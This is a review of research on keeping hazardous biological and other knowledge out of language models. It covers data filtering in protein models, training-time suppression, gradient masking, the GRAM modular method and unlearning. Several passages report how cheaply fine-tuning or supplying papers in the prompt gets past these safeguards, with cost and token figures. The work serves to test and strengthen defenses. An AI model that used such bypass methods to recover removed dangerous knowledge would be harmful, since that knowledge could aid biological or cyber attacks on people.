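Specialised biological models are usually open-weight, and their developers have preferred to safeguard them by filtering the pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this safeguard holds up.

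A protein language model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. The researchers trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The narrowest filter on the training data removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

The models were tested on three tasks: filling in hidden letters in protein sequences, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering worsened performance on viral proteins. On other proteins, it barely affected the first two tasks, and the two largest filtered models did slightly better on the third.

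Filtering out viral proteins hurt performance on them more in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the gains were 0.232 in unfiltered models and 0.231 in filtered ones.

These averages combine very different results for different virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family it lowered the correlation by only 0.018, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing on this task.

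Fine-tuning on the removed families restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost $47 to $79. It used less than half a percent of the computation in the original training. The cost rose with model size, from about $15 at 650 million weights, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

The estimate leaves out the work of finding the sequences, but most of them are public. It also assumes the attacker knows how to fine-tune a model. The study trained each model only once and measured skill at predicting proteins, which isn't the same as the ability to design something harmful.

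*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses the same safeguard in models such as Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Scale Labs, which published the underlying study, reports that fine-tuning quickly recovered excluded knowledge in some cases. Simple probes also found potentially dangerous signals already in the models, so filtering had not kept out everything related to the excluded sequences.

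The computation is cheap for language models, too. Maiwald and colleagues put one of the *Deep Ignorance* retraining runs at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker little, but argue that the main obstacle is getting good training data. Their argument is plausible for secret laboratory methods, but much less so for published papers or viral sequences.

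### Adding suppression during training

Even after a filter removes documents on a subject, a model can learn some of that subject from the texts that remain. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore used the removed documents as negative examples. They trained models of up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and filtered out a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

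They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the results were:

| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Filtering of single words and phrases | 230,000 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the attack take about 20 times longer than filtering alone did, with little damage to general ability. But the attack still needed only two million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text the model trained on, and the extra resistance may come from a barrier that slows learning rather than from the removal of more knowledge. When the researchers continued the attack, the suppressed model's advantage over word-level filtering disappeared on medical questions.

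O'Brien and colleagues had tried a different addition to filtering, mixing false biology into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, trains the model on the hazardous texts but controls which weights those texts update. It does this by blocking the gradients to the other weights.

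Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the hazardous subject. Write $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ for their weights and $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ for all the others. Training then depends on a text's label:

- On hazardous text, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
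- On text that is clearly harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the others learn to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, the whole network predicts and learns as usual.

In the simplest kind of training, with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, an update on hazardous text is

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}}\mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}$$

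After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero for good.

The main advantage of gradient masking over filtering is that it tolerates missed documents. When a hazardous text gets past a filter, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, the reserved weights already specialise in the subject, so they absorb much of what the model learns from an unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model. When they left some Spanish texts unlabelled, filtering soon stopped working well, while gradient masking declined more slowly.

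They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At the same general ability, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did, but gradient masking needed about 6% more computation to reach that ability. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of retraining after gradient masking, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU.

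These figures are hundreds of times higher than those of Glarou and Jaggi, who also found that RMU slightly increased a filtered model's resistance. The studies' targets probably differed in difficulty. Shilov and colleagues' attacker had to match a model that had studied all of Wikipedia's biology articles, while Glarou and Jaggi's had to match a model trained on general web pages at predicting medical papers, and a model may learn enough of the papers' style from a few of them to do that. This makes it hard to compare the number of tokens an attack needs across studies.

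### GRAM

Filtering and gradient masking give everyone the same reduced model. A developer who relies on filtering would have to train separate models to give vaccine researchers virology but not hacking, and network defenders the reverse. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) set out to get all these versions from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), comes from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

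GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject, alongside the layer's ordinary MLP, which they call the core. The output of the combined layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the incoming signal, $E_1$ is the core and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on.

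When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but the core only sometimes does. When the model trains on general text, the core learns, and training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of what the model learned from the virology texts.

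The separation is a compromise because the core needs some exposure to the subject to use the module well. In the main experiment, the core learned from about half of the batches of sensitive text. The model had 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The training data contained about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text.

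The researchers scored each model on a subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that subject equally well. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the GRAM model scored 61% on a topic that had been switched off, while a model trained without that topic scored 65%. Both scores are high because the models learn most of the same language from other stories. On general stories, GRAM scored 94% and the filtered model scored 96%.

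In the main experiment, deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering, and general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on text about the deleted subjects. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering did, while an unlearned model regained almost all of the deleted knowledge. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, and the researchers expect a larger one to recover more.

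When labels were removed from half of the training data, GRAM isolated the sensitive topics much better than filtering did. However, the labels were removed at random, and a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method in an otherwise ordinary paper.

The results held across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between having a module and losing it, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, grew as models got larger. But larger models were still better at the deleted subject than smaller ones in absolute terms, so a large enough model might remain dangerous without its module.

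An alternative to GRAM is to train a model on filtered data and then train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. This did about as well as GRAM in the main tests, but performance fell when several adapters were switched on together. GRAM's four modules worked together without this loss, which gives 16 possible versions of the model.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The experiments measured text prediction, not practical tasks, and nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the method's co-developer, AE Studio, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named GRAM as one of several promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

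### Getting it right before training

Fixing a mistake in a filter can require another full training run, while fixing one in a forget set requires another deletion, which can take minutes on a small model. In *Deep Ignorance*, training took more than 100 times as much computation as filtering. Rerunning the filter would therefore take comparatively little computation, but the developer would have to train the model again to see the effect. Testing filters on small models first would help, although the protein study suggests that their effect changes with model size.

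Developers can compensate by filtering broadly, but this also removes harmless science. According to Shilov and colleagues, one setting of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. EleutherAI was surprised by how little over-filtering hurt general scores and now considers under-filtering the more common problem. But general scores can obscure damage in particular subjects, and Chen and colleagues found that strict filters mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. GRAM avoids some of this damage because vetted users can keep the module, but it can't cleanly separate facts that vetted users and everyone else both need.

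Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. An attacker who already has the right paper gains less from the model, but the model could still explain the paper or combine it with others. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, and models with both defenses resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. Fine-tuning a model and also putting an abstract in its prompt defeated every combination of defenses.

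On a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. The company can serve a filtered model to everyone and, for vetted users, let the model read from a database of sensitive papers.

### Models that already exist

Keeping hazardous knowledge out or separate from the start doesn't help with a model that has already learned it. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that such knowledge often enters through web-scale data or fine-tuning by other companies, and the developer may have had little chance to filter either. Unlearning is then the only way to remove the knowledge from the weights without retraining the model.

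*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes REX, a method meant to give already-trained models a removable part. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. REX adds new experts, trains the model to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then removes them. With gradient masking alone, the rest of the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, because masking controls where new knowledge goes but doesn't remove what the original experts already hold. The full method did better but still needed a final clean-up to delete what remained, so it still faces the difficulties of unlearning.

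Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as widely used in production language models, though EleutherAI complains that no developer says exactly what it removes or how much difference this makes. Anthropic lists classifiers and refusal training as the ways companies limit access to dangerous capabilities today. Neither Anthropic's post nor EleutherAI's names a released model whose developer relies on unlearning, though some developers may use it without saying so.
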